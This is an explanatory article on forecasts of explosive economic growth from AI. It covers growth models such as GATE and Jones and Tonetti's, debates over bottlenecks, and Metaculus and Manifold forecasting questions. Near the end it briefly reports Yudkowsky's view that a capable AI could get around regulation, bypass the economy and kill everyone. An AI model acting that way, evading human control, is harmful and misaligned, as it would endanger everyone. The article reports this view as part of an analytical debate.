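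Jones put most weight on tasks that resist automation. On this view, growth depends on the tasks AI does badly, because whatever it does well becomes cheap. Farming once made up about half of output in advanced economies and now makes up a few per cent, because machines made food cheap and people spent their money on other things. Computing has improved by more than 30% a year for decades without speeding up economic growth. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them wouldn't get anyone across town faster.

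The size of this effect depends on how easily people can replace one kind of output with another. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is below 1 when tasks depend heavily on one another. If AI makes every task abundant except a fraction f, and people move into the tasks that remain, Erdil and Besiroglu's model implies that output rises by a factor of

(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

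With a tenth of tasks left to people and σ at 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. In a case they consider pessimistic, with a quarter of tasks left and σ at one third, it rises eightfold, which is explosive only if it happens within about eight years.

Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson used a σ of two thirds and got a fourfold rise if people stay in their current tasks, but the formula above gives an eightfold rise if they move to the tasks AI can't do. Growth of 30% a year would produce a 50% gain in about 18 months and a fourfold rise in a little over five years. Both accept that partial automation produces a limited burst of growth, but they disagree about its size. Davidson expects AI systems to help automate the remaining tasks before the burst ends, for instance by designing robots.

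Davidson also suggested a route to 30% growth that needs little new technology. Average world income is about $10,000 a year, and some people already consume $1 million worth. Bringing everyone to that level within 18 years would mean growth of about 30% a year. Jones answered that poor countries lag mainly because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and that nobody had explained how AI would fix those. Davidson thought that a shortage of skills also explains much of the gap, and that AI could supply the skills. Jones declined to give a number but considered 30% growth very unlikely. He found a decade of it more plausible than a longer run, since 25 years at that rate would make people about 700 times richer.

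### Whether world output would show the change

In *Comments on GWP Growth*, another review of Davidson's draft, Anton Korinek questioned world output as a measure. Much of the energy and maintenance that AI systems use would count as intermediate inputs, like a bakery's flour, and so add nothing directly to world output.

Korinek imagined two islands, where people on one sell oil to AI systems on the other and buy remarkable services in return. The AI economy almost doubles every year, but its services make up only a small part of what people buy, and its demand for energy raises people's costs. Human output grows modestly and might shrink. Korinek called an AI takeoff with stagnant human output one of his central scenarios.

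Erdil and Besiroglu are less worried about measurement. They put the chance that official statistics would miss an explosion at only 10–33%, because statistical agencies would have larger budgets and better tools. They also note that output might include AI systems' purchases if those systems could own property. These points address faulty measurement better than they address Korinek's argument, in which the islanders measure their own output correctly. Davidson accepted this distinction and told Jones that 30% growth could plausibly last longer if output included AI systems' consumption than if it included only people's.

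Korinek also doubted that anyone could predict from past growth when such AI will arrive. He compared this to a biologist extrapolating the size of animals up to the dinosaurs and predicting creatures tall enough to touch the moon. He suggested watching for signs that production shows increasing returns to everything that can be accumulated, and at the time he saw no clear trend in that direction. Davidson rewrote the report around that condition. Davidson and Korinek later wrote a working paper with Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden on when automating AI research produces explosive growth, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites it.

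Economic data also led Davidson to lower his probability of explosive growth before 2040. The economist William Nordhaus had proposed seven tests of whether the American economy was approaching explosive growth driven by information technology. On data up to 2014, five were negative, and the other two suggested a date around 2100. Davidson left his estimate for the second half of the century almost unchanged, because he didn't know how much warning such data would give.

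## Simulation models that link automation to growth

Growth theory shows under what conditions output would accelerate, and Cotra's calculation gives a date when a training run would become affordable. Simulation models combine the two by calculating computing, automation and output year by year.

The main example is the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE. Epoch AI released it in March 2025, with a website where anyone can change the settings and see the results. Ege Erdil, who reviewed the case for explosive growth with Besiroglu in 2023, started the project and built the first prototype.

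### How GATE produces a growth path

GATE models a feedback loop in which investment buys computing, more computing lets AI do more tasks, automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for further investment. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), gives equations for each step.

The stock of AI hardware, Q, is the number of operations it can perform in a year. It changes according to

change in Q per year = I × H − 0.3 × Q

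I is spending on new hardware, and H is the number of operations each dollar of hardware can perform per year, about 10¹⁸ at the start. The last term is the 30% of hardware that fails or becomes obsolete each year. Research spending raises H and improves algorithms, with diminishing returns and up to a fixed ceiling. A chip factory takes about two years to build, so rapid expansion costs disproportionately more, and I is smaller than the sum investors pay.

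Computing then determines the share of tasks that AI can do, a:

a = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C − log C₀) / (log C₁ − log C₀)

C is the size of the largest training run, adjusted for better algorithms and for the extra computing a model can use while it works. At C₁, about 3 × 10³⁶ operations, AI can do every task. Epoch AI took that figure from Cotra's report. Below C₀, about 3 × 10³⁰ operations, the automated share of tasks stays at 10%, Epoch AI's estimate of what computers do already. Between C₀ and C₁, each tenfold increase in C automates another 15% of tasks.

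Output comes from a production function like the one in Davidson's report:

Y = A × K^0.35 × E^0.65

E = (average of xᵢ^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

K is ordinary capital and E is effective labour. For each task i, xᵢ is the number of people doing it plus, if AI can do it, the number of "digital workers". A digital worker is enough computing to replace one person at that task. A is constant, so technology outside AI doesn't improve.

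The parameter ρ sets the strength of the bottlenecks. GATE allows only negative values, which put the elasticity of substitution below 1. The default of −0.65 gives an elasticity of about 0.6.

Each year, an imaginary planner divides output among consumption, AI hardware, research and ordinary capital, and divides computing between training and running models. The planner aims to maximise a typical household's long-run welfare from consumption. In the default version, the planner knows exactly how much computing each task will require.

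| Setting | Default | Range offered to users |
|---|---|---|
| World output at the start | $110 trillion | $105–115 trillion |
| Tasks already automated | 10% | 5–20% |
| Computing needed to automate every task | 3 × 10³⁶ | 10³³–10⁴¹ |
| Substitution parameter, ρ | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 |
| Operations a year per dollar of hardware | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁷–10¹⁹ |
| Operations a year for a digital worker on the easiest task | 10¹⁵ | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |

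### The default run and its jump in 2027

Epoch AI's launch post for its *GATE* model (2025) describes growth of 2 to 20 times the usual 3% during the period of automation, or about 6–60% a year. World output in the model grows by 23% in 2027, and *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), a survey of such models, gives 30% a year by 2035. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), Epoch AI's follow-up, reports that under the model's default settings growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do only 30% of tasks, while growth above 30% requires AI to do roughly 50–70% of them.

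The default costs of running AI partly explain why growth rises so early. At the starting price, $200 billion of hardware performs 2 × 10²⁹ operations a year. A task 30% of the way up GATE's scale of difficulty needs about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations a year per digital worker, provided a large enough model exists. The hardware could supply 400 billion digital workers for that task, against a human workforce of 3.6 billion. For the hardest tasks, it could supply only 200,000. Labor for easy tasks becomes almost unlimited as soon as AI can do them, and growth then depends on how quickly AI takes over further tasks.

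Bottlenecks limit the gain from each increase in automation. If people move to the tasks that AI can't do, going from 10% to 30% of tasks automated multiplies effective labour by at most 1.9. Output rises by about half with existing capital, and to as much as 1.9 times its original level once capital has grown to match. An economy growing at 20% a year would achieve that whole increase in three and a half years, so growth stays high only if automation keeps spreading. After full automation, models of this kind tend to settle at a high but steady growth rate, because productivity (A) stays fixed.

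The jump in 2027 results from the planner's spending. Potlogea and Ho report that the planner puts about $25 trillion into AI in 2025, nearly a quarter of world output. They compare this with the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data centres. If rapid expansion added no extra cost, $25 trillion would buy enough hardware to perform 2.5 × 10³¹ operations a year, half a million times the number used in the largest training run when the simulation starts. The planner spends this much because full automation would replace labour that now earns about $50 trillion a year.

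Potlogea and Ho call the early path "far too aggressive to be plausible" and consider 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely; the IMF expects 3.4%. Epoch AI also calls the immediate surge in investment unrealistic and recommends against treating the results as precise predictions. One reason it gives, which applies especially to physical work, is that GATE's digital workers can replace people at any task without robots or other equipment.

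The technical paper lists further omissions from GATE, including shortages of training data and competition between AI companies. The model also leaves out the time needed to move data between chips, which by one estimate severely limits training runs larger than about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ operations. Some omissions instead lower the growth it projects, such as the possibility that AI also speeds up research outside computing. Including that effect would make growth head towards infinity under many settings, and the planner's problem would become hard to solve.

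### Cautious investors, immobile workers and outside reviews

Epoch AI built three optional additions to its model to make the results less extreme. In the first, the planner underestimates the benefits of research, as companies do when competitors can copy their discoveries. In the second, the planner is unsure how far automation can go. The third keeps workers from moving to other tasks when AI takes over their own, which makes the remaining bottlenecks as severe as possible.

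Potlogea and Ho ran a cautious version with all three. Its planner counted only a tenth of the benefit of research spending and assigned a 50% chance to automation stopping at 30% of tasks. Output grew 12% a year when 40% of tasks were automated, similar to the fastest growth in East Asia during the twentieth century. Growth still became explosive around full automation. Undervaluing research barely changed the initial investment, but adding uncertainty reduced it from 24% of world output to about 15%.

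In this version, the planner is unsure whether AI can automate every task, but the equations always allow it to do so eventually, and the planner learns this once automation passes 30%. The cautious run therefore shows how doubt might delay investment, but not what would happen if the doubt were justified. This makes its explosive ending limited evidence about the chance of explosive growth.

Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, praised its treatment of hardware and software but objected to the fixed value of ρ. AI might first assist experienced staff and later supervise or replace them, which would change the relationship between people and machines during the period the model covers. Golub thought many of the qualitative results might not hold if that happened. He also wanted a fuller account of new tasks for people, and of taxes and subsidies that would make real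 investment differ from the planner's.

The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin were more sceptical. In Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about GATE, they put the chance of the 2027 figure at around one in a thousand. Growth that large would require average output to rise hugely across the whole world, including among people who mine ore by hand. They considered the curve linking computing to automation arbitrary. Benzell also objected that GATE requires the same elasticity for every pair of tasks, even trimming a hedge and driving a bus.

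Benzell couldn't tell where the starting figure of 10% automation came from. The paper bases it on the share of world output spent on computing and on a study of automation in the United States from 1987 to 2017. The objection to the automation curve is harder to answer, because the setting for when automation starts largely determines when growth rises, and Epoch AI describes its evidence for that setting as weak.

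### Davidson's takeoff model and Korinek and Suh's scenarios

GATE's automation curve builds on Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*, which focuses on the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that automating a task would be profitable and that organisations could do it within a year if they prioritised it.

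Davidson also measures the effect on output by how long growth takes to rise from 5% to 20% a year. Another measure, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, compares successive doubling times. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Davidson's best guess was that a couple of doublings would each take a third or a quarter as long as the one before, and that later doublings would each take slightly more than half as long as the one before. For example, if output doubles in 24 years, then in six, then in two, average annual growth rises from 3% to 12% and then to 41%. Davidson also gave a probability above 20% that some doubling would be more than eight times as fast as the previous one.

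Those are Davidson's own judgments, and he warns that his measures of output leave out various delays in putting AI to use. Physical capital is an important bottleneck in his model. With capital and technology held fixed, even unlimited cognitive labour would raise output only about fourfold, because it can't replace all the physical inputs that something like a house requires. Output can rise further only as firms build more equipment or technology improves.

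The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assumed the speed of automation in their 2024 scenarios, instead of deriving it from investment. Tasks differ in complexity, and AI can do any task below a level that rises exponentially. Cunningham summarises three cases:

- In "business as usual", there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, so some always remain for people.
- In the baseline scenario for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI can do every task within 20 years, and growth rises about tenfold to 18% a year. Wages eventually fall by about 85%.
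- In the aggressive AGI scenario, full automation takes five years and output doubles every four years.

On these figures, growth in the aggressive scenario is about 19% a year, and the scenario differs mainly in that the boom comes earlier. Neither AGI scenario, as summarised, reaches 30% a year. The 20-year period is an assumption, so the 18% figure is not a forecast for 2044.

### Models in which the hardest tasks slow growth

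Models that put more weight on bottlenecks give very different growth paths. The most developed is in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), by Charles I. Jones and Christopher Tonetti. Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, is not the Benjamin Jones who reviewed Davidson's report. Jones and Tonetti first measured how automation has affected the American economy since 1950, then projected those effects forward. They call tasks "weak links" because output depends on the scarcest ones, as a chain depends on its weakest link.

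In Jones and Tonetti's model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms switch to machines when those become cheaper. Machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most historical productivity growth came from using machines for more tasks. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT estimate which tasks were automated in each year, which they call "heroic".

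Jones and Tonetti estimate that 33% of tasks were automated in 1950 and 81% in 2023, while GATE starts at 10% in 2025. The two measures differ because Jones and Tonetti count every kind of machine and start from tasks that people did generations ago. A statement such as "growth exceeds 20% when AI can do 30% of tasks" is therefore meaningful only under GATE's definition.

The models also differ in how easily one task can make up for another. Epoch AI based its elasticity of 0.6 on published estimates for the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They argue that estimates of how easily capital replaces labour overstate the figure for individual tasks, because those estimates include the effect of firms automating more tasks. The table uses Erdil and Besiroglu's bottleneck formula to give the greatest possible rise in effective labour if automated tasks can be done in unlimited amounts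 and people move to the remaining tasks.

| Share of tasks automated | Elasticity 0.6 (GATE) | Elasticity 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times | 2.7 times |
| 70% | 21 times | 5.6 times |
| 90% | 345 times | 27 times |

Jones and Tonetti also calculated the effect of AI with unlimited productivity in all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy. They found a one-off rise in output of only 18%, assuming that the people whose work AI takes over produce nothing in other jobs.

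The share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, although the amount of computing has risen enormously. This is evidence for a low elasticity, and good evidence that computing alone runs into limits. It is weaker evidence about AI that can take over the tasks earlier computers could not do.

Jones and Tonetti add research to their model to project growth. A constant share of output funds research, the resulting ideas improve machines much more than people, and better machines take over tasks in both production and research. They run the model with two speeds of improvement.

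In the first case, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth in income per person rises only from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than on the old trend. For about 75 years, it hardly matters whether AI can eventually do every task or must leave 3% to people.

In the second case, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. If machines can eventually do every essential task, income becomes infinite before 2060, so growth must pass 30% a year between 2040 and 2060. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls back towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve.

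Even the slow case is close to a threshold. Jones and Tonetti combine the returns to research, the role of machines and the reinvestment of output into a single number, Φ. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth settles in the long run at

Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth, set at 1% a year. The historical case has a Φ of 0.95, which gives eventual growth of 19% a year, though the economy takes a very long time to approach it. With 0.90 the figure would be 9%, and with 0.97 it would be 32%. The slow growth of the next few decades is a firmer result than anything the model implies about the distant future. The draft itself warns that its numbers may change.

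Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, accepts much of this reasoning but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because automation may come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow. The post gives a growth rate of 13% in 2040 for their fastest case, apparently from a different draft of their paper. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces most of the disagreement to weak links. Both sides accept that bottlenecks exist, and Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, agrees that growth would accelerate once AI had removed the vast majority of them. They disagree about how long that will take and whether a few essential tasks will remain as bottlenecks.

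*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) examines the second of these points for physical work. If computing is limited, people can keep essential physical jobs simply because automating them would take too much computing. If computing grows without limit, people keep such jobs only if at least one of them can't be automated with any amount of computing. GATE assumes that no such job exists. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model, in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

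The economist Daron Acemoglu reached a much lower figure in 2024 by fixing the extent of automation in advance. He assumed that AI could affect 20% of American tasks and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. If labour costs fall by 27% on each automated task, productivity rises by no more than 0.71% over the decade. His estimate is for AI with limited abilities, so it doesn't contradict a model of what happens after full automation.

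### From a model run to a probability

A model run shows what follows if the model's equations and settings are correct, but not how likely they are to be correct. Epoch AI tells users that GATE's results are conditional forecasts and don't represent Epoch AI's own expectations. Erdil makes the same distinction in a comment that Cunningham quotes. He says he doesn't expect American growth to average 30% a year over the next ten years, although the model gives that result with some reasonable settings, and that "my timelines for that kind of growth are longer".

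Default settings described as "central" don't generally produce the median outcome, even if every input is set to its median, because errors in different inputs can combine unevenly. Runs with extreme settings are also easy to misread, because a combination of extreme values can be much less likely than each value alone. If two independent inputs each have a 5% chance of being as low as some value, the chance that both are that low is 0.25%.

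To turn GATE into a forecast, a researcher would replace each setting with a probability distribution, account for correlations between settings, and run the model thousands of times. They would then give less weight to runs that contradict what has already happened. The default run would lose most of its weight because it has the world investing a quarter of its output in AI in 2025, which didn't happen. The share of the remaining weight on runs that reach 30% growth by a given date would be the probability of reaching it by then, but only if GATE's equations are right.

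Uncertainty about the equations requires a further step. If a forecaster gives each model m a weight w, then

P(30% growth by 2050) = Σ w_m × P(30% growth by 2050, given model m)

Suppose that growth reaches 30% by 2050 in 70% of runs of a model like GATE, 20% of runs of one like Jones and Tonetti's fast case, and no runs of one like their slow case. A forecaster who gives these models weights of 20%, 30% and 50% gets a probability of 20%. Swapping the first and last weights raises it to 41%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the choice between models can matter as much as the settings within one. The forecaster must also allow for obstacles that every model leaves out, such as regulation or war.

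Potlogea and Ho don't attempt such a calculation. They treat GATE as a reason to take explosive growth more seriously, and criticise only extreme confidence, such as putting the probability of explosive growth by the end of the century below 1% or above 99%.

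## Questions on forecasting platforms

Turning a set of model runs into a probability requires deciding how much to trust each model. Users of forecasting websites make that judgment themselves and enter the resulting number. Most public questions about very fast growth are on Metaculus, whose users earn points for accurate forecasts, and Manifold, whose users trade with a play currency called mana.

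### How the two sites arrive at a number

A Metaculus user answers a yes-or-no question with a probability. If the question is about a date or an amount, the user draws a curve that spreads the probability over the possible answers. The community prediction is a median in which recent forecasts count for more than old ones. How extreme the outlying answers are doesn't affect a median, so it can differ from the mean when opinion is lopsided. By September 2024, for example, 165 users had estimated the chance of a year of 30% growth after human-level AI. Metaculus displayed the median, 57%, but the mean was 51.7%, because forecasts below the median tended to be further from it than forecasts above it.

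On Manifold, a "yes" share pays one mana if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 0.25 mana corresponds to a probability of 25%. A trader who thinks the chance is 40% expects to gain 0.15 mana on each share bought at that price, and buying shares pushes the price up. A trader who thinks the event is less likely than 25% buys "no" shares at 0.75 mana each. Anyone can write a question on Manifold, and its author usually decides how it resolves, whereas moderators review Metaculus questions before they open.

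### Deadlines and dates

In the simplest question with a deadline, *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, Kiely (2020) asked in October 2020 whether output would double over some four-year period by 2050. Metaculus also has a question without a deadline, in which users predict the first year that real world GDP will exceed "130% of its highest level from any previous year". In another, they predict when average growth over ten years will first exceed 6%.

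Other questions are about amounts. In Metaculus' *What will the maximum world real GDP growth in percentage points be*, users estimate the fastest growth in any single year of this century. Metaculus' *What will real Gross World Product be in 2047* (2020) is about the level of output. Barnett's *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030?* (2020) is about growth in a much nearer year. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, wrote several of the best-known growth questions on both sites. In 2023 he also bet against Caplan, and Metaculus users have forecast who will win.

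| Metaculus question | Forecasters | Probability or median | Middle half of the distribution | Date of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output doubles within four years, before 2050 | 92 | 43% | – | October 2025 |
| Output first exceeds 130% of its earlier peak | 114 | January 2055 | December 2035 to 2123 | October 2025 |
| Ten-year average growth first exceeds 6% | 36 | December 2052 | December 2037 to 2123 | about 2025 |
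| Highest growth in any year this century | 52 | 11.3% | 7.2% to 28.9% | August 2026 |
| Output in 2047, in 2020 dollars | 52 | $348 trillion | $191 trillion to $1,115 trillion | about 2025 |
| Growth in 2030 | 36 | 3.8% | – | 2025 or 2026 |
| Caplan wins: output never exceeds 130% of its earlier peak by 1 January 2043 | 43 | 85% | – | about 2025 |

The forecast for 2047 can be converted to a growth rate using a question that Metaculus lists beside the one by RyanBeck, in which 13 users put output in 2025 at $102 trillion, also in 2020 dollars. If both groups had the same measure in mind, the median for 2047 implies average growth of 5.7% a year over 22 years. The lower quartile implies 2.9%, which is close to normal, and the upper quartile implies 11.5%. Users gave a 5.4% chance to output above $100,000 trillion in 2047, about a thousand times today's level, and a 4.6% chance to output below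 $50 trillion, half of today's, which would take a catastrophe. Most of the distribution therefore lies between ordinary and explosive growth, a range that a question with a 30% threshold can't show.

The question about Caplan's bet seems to imply a 15% chance of explosive growth by 2043, but the real figure may be lower. The bet is cancelled if either man dies before it resolves (Caplan 2023, *Explosive Growth Bet*). A user who takes the question literally would count a cancelled bet as one that Caplan didn't win, so some of the 15% may reflect the chance of a death over nearly two decades.

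### Manifold's criteria for a 30% year

Barnett wrote a series of Manifold questions that differ only in their deadlines. In mid-2025, traders gave a 3% chance that world output would grow 30% in a single year before 2027 (19 traders), a 25% chance before 2035 (44 traders) and a 45% chance before 2043 (30 traders). A version with a 2040 deadline was at 36%. By February 2026, the chance for 2035 was 24%, according to the related questions listed with Manifold's *Global GDP growth rate below 2.5% in 2025*. The IMF estimates 3.1% growth for 2026, so the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no".

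The resolution criteria have five clauses.

1. The definition makes GWP the combined gross national product of all countries. A country's national product counts what its residents earn anywhere in the world, while its domestic product counts what anyone produces inside its borders. For the whole world the two totals should be equal, because income that one country receives from abroad is a payment by another.
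2. The calculation is peak-relative. If the highest output up to 2025 is $100 trillion, output in 2026 must be above $130 trillion. A rise of exactly 30% falls short, and recovery from a slump doesn't count.
3. The main data sources are the World Bank, the IMF and the United Nations. The clause doesn't fix a method for converting currencies, although the choice of method is already enough to separate the World Bank's growth figure for 2025 from the IMF's.
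4. One institution's figure is enough for a "yes", and another "highly credible institution" can supply it. This makes a "yes" somewhat easier, because if growth is close to 30%, at least one of several estimates may fall above the line.
5. The figures must be adjusted for inflation, and Barnett may exclude any source that he considers unreliable.

The fourth clause is also unclear about whether 2034 counts. The question covers every year before 2035, but the clause makes the answer "no" if nobody has recorded a large enough increase "before 2035". Statistical agencies publish a year's output after the year is over, so a literal reader would leave out 2034. The fifth clause gives Barnett considerable discretion, and he has a personal stake in the 2043 version, which matches his bet with Caplan.

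Even so, these criteria are more careful than most. Manifold's *World GDP grows by an order of magnitude in 10 years?* was priced at 10%, with 17 traders. It resolves as "no" if output hasn't doubled after ten years or hasn't grown tenfold, so the first condition is redundant. Tenfold growth in ten years averages 26% a year, so it could happen without any year above 30%.

A question's title can also differ from its resolution criteria. Manifold's *Will the US set a new annual GDP growth rate record high* copies a Metaculus question that treats 1950's 8.7% growth as the record. American output grew by about 17–19% a year from 1941 to 1943, so growth of 9% would produce a "yes" without setting a record. The market probability of growth above 8.7% in some year before 2030 was 24%, with 15 traders.

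### Which doubling comes first

Some questions are about the order of events instead of their dates. In February 2018, Christiano proposed that a takeoff counts as slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling. Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018), the best known of these questions, opened the next month with his wording. Christiano added that the same should hold for other pairs, such as eight years and two, and Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022) covers that pair.

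| Slower doubling | Faster doubling | Forecasters | Probability that the slower one comes first | Date of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four years (18.9% a year) | One year (100%) | 222 | 57% | October 2025 |
| Eight years (9.1% a year) | Two years (41%) | 45 | 61% | October 2025 |

The test measures the speed of "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) explains that people had described takeoffs as slow, moderate or fast without clear criteria for when one had happened. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, used "slow" for decades or centuries and "fast" for minutes to days. Christiano cared about whether AI would visibly transform the economy before it became powerful enough to be extremely dangerous, and his version captures this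 using only output data. A four-year doubling would give governments and researchers warning of that danger.

The word "complete" is essential because when output doubles in a single year, it has usually also doubled over the four years ending with that year. The four-year period must therefore finish before the one-year doubling begins. Suppose that growth is 10%, 15%, 20% and 35% in successive years, then 60%, then 100%. Output doubles over the first four years, so the answer is "yes". If growth is instead 3%, 3%, 10%, 40% and then 100%, output rises by only 63% in the four years before the doubling, so the answer is "no" despite several years of clear acceleration.

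AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for past cases in which world output doubled over some period without having already doubled within a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BCE and another, less certain, between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, around the start of agriculture. The three centuries after 1300 came close, but output had already doubled in the 1,200 years up to 1200. By this standard the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff. The evidence for the two early cases is weak because the output estimates for those millennia are sparse and very rough.

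Christiano's wording doesn't cover the case where output never doubles in four years or in one. Whoever settles the question after its due date, 1 January 2050, could then void it or count it as a "no", and the choice changes what the 57% means. If it counts as a "no", the probability of a "yes" by 2050 can't exceed the probability of a four-year doubling by then, which Metaculus users put at 43%. The two numbers are consistent only if users treat the ordering question as conditional on such a doubling. In that case there would be about a 25% chance of a slow takeoff before 2050 (0.43 × 0.57), an 18% chance of a fast one and a 57% chance of neither (1 − 0.43). The eight-year version, due a day earlier, has the same gap.

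Yudkowsky answers "no" to Christiano's question because he expects growth to stay around 5% a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone (*Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"*, Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). If an AI that consumes the solar system within days counts as doubling output in a year, that doubling would come first. If only official statistics count, neither doubling would happen, and nobody would be alive to settle the question.

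Part of his argument is that technology can improve without raising output much. He thought that by 2021 scientists could design a vaccine in a day and the remaining delay came from bureaucracy, so designing one in an hour would add little. He expects the same of AI in general, with regulation and slow adoption keeping output on its trend until a system is capable enough to get around them. Such a system could also bypass the economy altogether. A four-year doubling requires developers to build very useful AI, firms to adopt it throughout the economy, and governments to allow this, all during a period of at least four years without a much more powerful system.

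Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether a slightly weaker AI would have nearly as much effect as a stronger one. Christiano expects it to, because developers will try to make each generation more useful, as they do with other technologies. Yudkowsky answers that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but far less than 10% of their effect on the world. Christiano had already argued that chimpanzees show little about products that companies deliberately improve, because evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness. His argument is a good reason to expect useful AI before overwhelming AI, but it doesn't show that adoption would be fast enough to double world output in four years. The eight-year version needs growth of only 9% a year for its slower doubling, so it is a better test for someone who expects gradual progress and slow adoption.

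### Growth after human-level AI

Metaculus users have also forecast growth after human-level AI arrives. The oldest question of this kind, from January 2020, is also by Barnett and asks whether growth will reach at least 30% in any of the 15 years after such AI arrives. It has 174 forecasters, more than most growth questions, and a community prediction of 58%. It is due to resolve in 2100, so if the AI arrives after 2085, the 15 years will run past that date.

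The user nostramus based another question on Cotra's definition of transformative AI, under which growth rises to 20–30% a year. Users estimate how many years will pass between the arrival of AGI and the first year in which world output is 25% higher than in any earlier year. The 25% threshold is the midpoint of Cotra's range. A negative answer means the growth comes before AGI. In Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual* (2024), users forecast average growth instead of the timing of a single exceptional year.

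In Metaculus' *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%, how many*, users estimate the number of operations in the largest training run before explosive growth begins.

| Metaculus question | Forecasters | Probability or median | Middle half of the distribution | Date of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 30% growth in one of the 15 years after human-level AI | 174 | 58% | – | October 2025 |
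| Years from AGI to output 25% above any earlier year | 65 | 3.4 | –1.6 to 13.7 | October 2025 |
| Average annual growth five years after AGI | 32 | 9.4% | 3.9% to 23.3% | about 2025 |
| Operations in the largest training run before the first year above 30% | 8 | 5.5 × 10³⁰ | 4.1 × 10²⁸ to 1.1 × 10³⁹ | June 2026 |

A median gap of 3.4 years is compatible with average growth of 9.4%. If the average covers the five years after AGI, output rises by 57% in that time, about the same as with one year of 25% growth and four years of 6%. The distribution for growth is wide. Users gave a 25% chance to growth below 3.9%, which is close to growth without AGI and would be consistent with the views of economists who stress bottlenecks. They also gave a 3.1% chance to output shrinking by more than 5% a year, and a 2.5% chance to growth above 100%.

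The lower quartile of the gap is negative, meaning that users saw a one-in-four chance of output jumping by 25% at least 19 months before AGI. That could happen if many specialised systems transformed the economy before any general one existed.

All of these forecasts depend on what counts as AGI or human-level AI. A user who pictures a system that passes a set of written tests should expect less growth than one who pictures a machine that can do any job, including physical ones. The five-year question is due to resolve on 1 January 2036, so AGI would have to arrive by about the start of 2031 for the five years to be over. Unless Metaculus moves the date, the forecast applies only to an early AGI, and growth might differ if AGI came later.

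The median of the computing forecast is about a twentieth of Cotra's anchor of 10³² operations for a brain-sized model with a short horizon, and better algorithms since 2020 could easily explain the difference. But only eight people made the forecast, and the middle half of their combined distribution spans more than ten powers of ten. In an earlier reading, the median was 1.5 × 10²⁹, nearly 40 times lower.

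### Scores and distant deadlines

Metaculus grades forecasts with a rule that rewards honesty. Its basic score for a yes-or-no question is

score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability that the user gave to whatever actually happened. A forecast of 50% scores zero and correct certainty scores 100, while a user who gave 1% to the event that occurred loses 564 points. Suppose that a user privately believes the probability of "yes" is q and enters x. The expected score is

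100 × (1 + q log₂ x + (1 − q) log₂(1 − x))

The expected score is highest where q/x = (1 − q)/(1 − x), which means x = q, so nobody can expect to gain by entering a probability they don't believe.

The rule does less to encourage hard work. Suppose a user's own research would lead to a 20% chance of a four-year doubling before 2050. Entering the community's 43% instead would lower the user's score by 17 points on average, if the research is right, but the user would probably not find out until 2050. The question about ten-year averages is due to resolve in 2170, 150 years after it opened. Kiely's question stops accepting forecasts at the start of 2030, so its final number will be 20 years old at the deadline. Metaculus also scores the forecasts that stand at a single moment, which for this question was 16 October 2020, two days after it opened.

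A deadline question can resolve "yes" as soon as the data arrive, but it can't resolve "no" until the deadline. Someone who expects explosive growth by 2030 may therefore be rewarded within a few years, while someone who expects none before 2050 has to wait until then. This gives people who expect explosive growth more reason to take part than people who doubt it, though users who expect AI to kill everyone have no use for the points.

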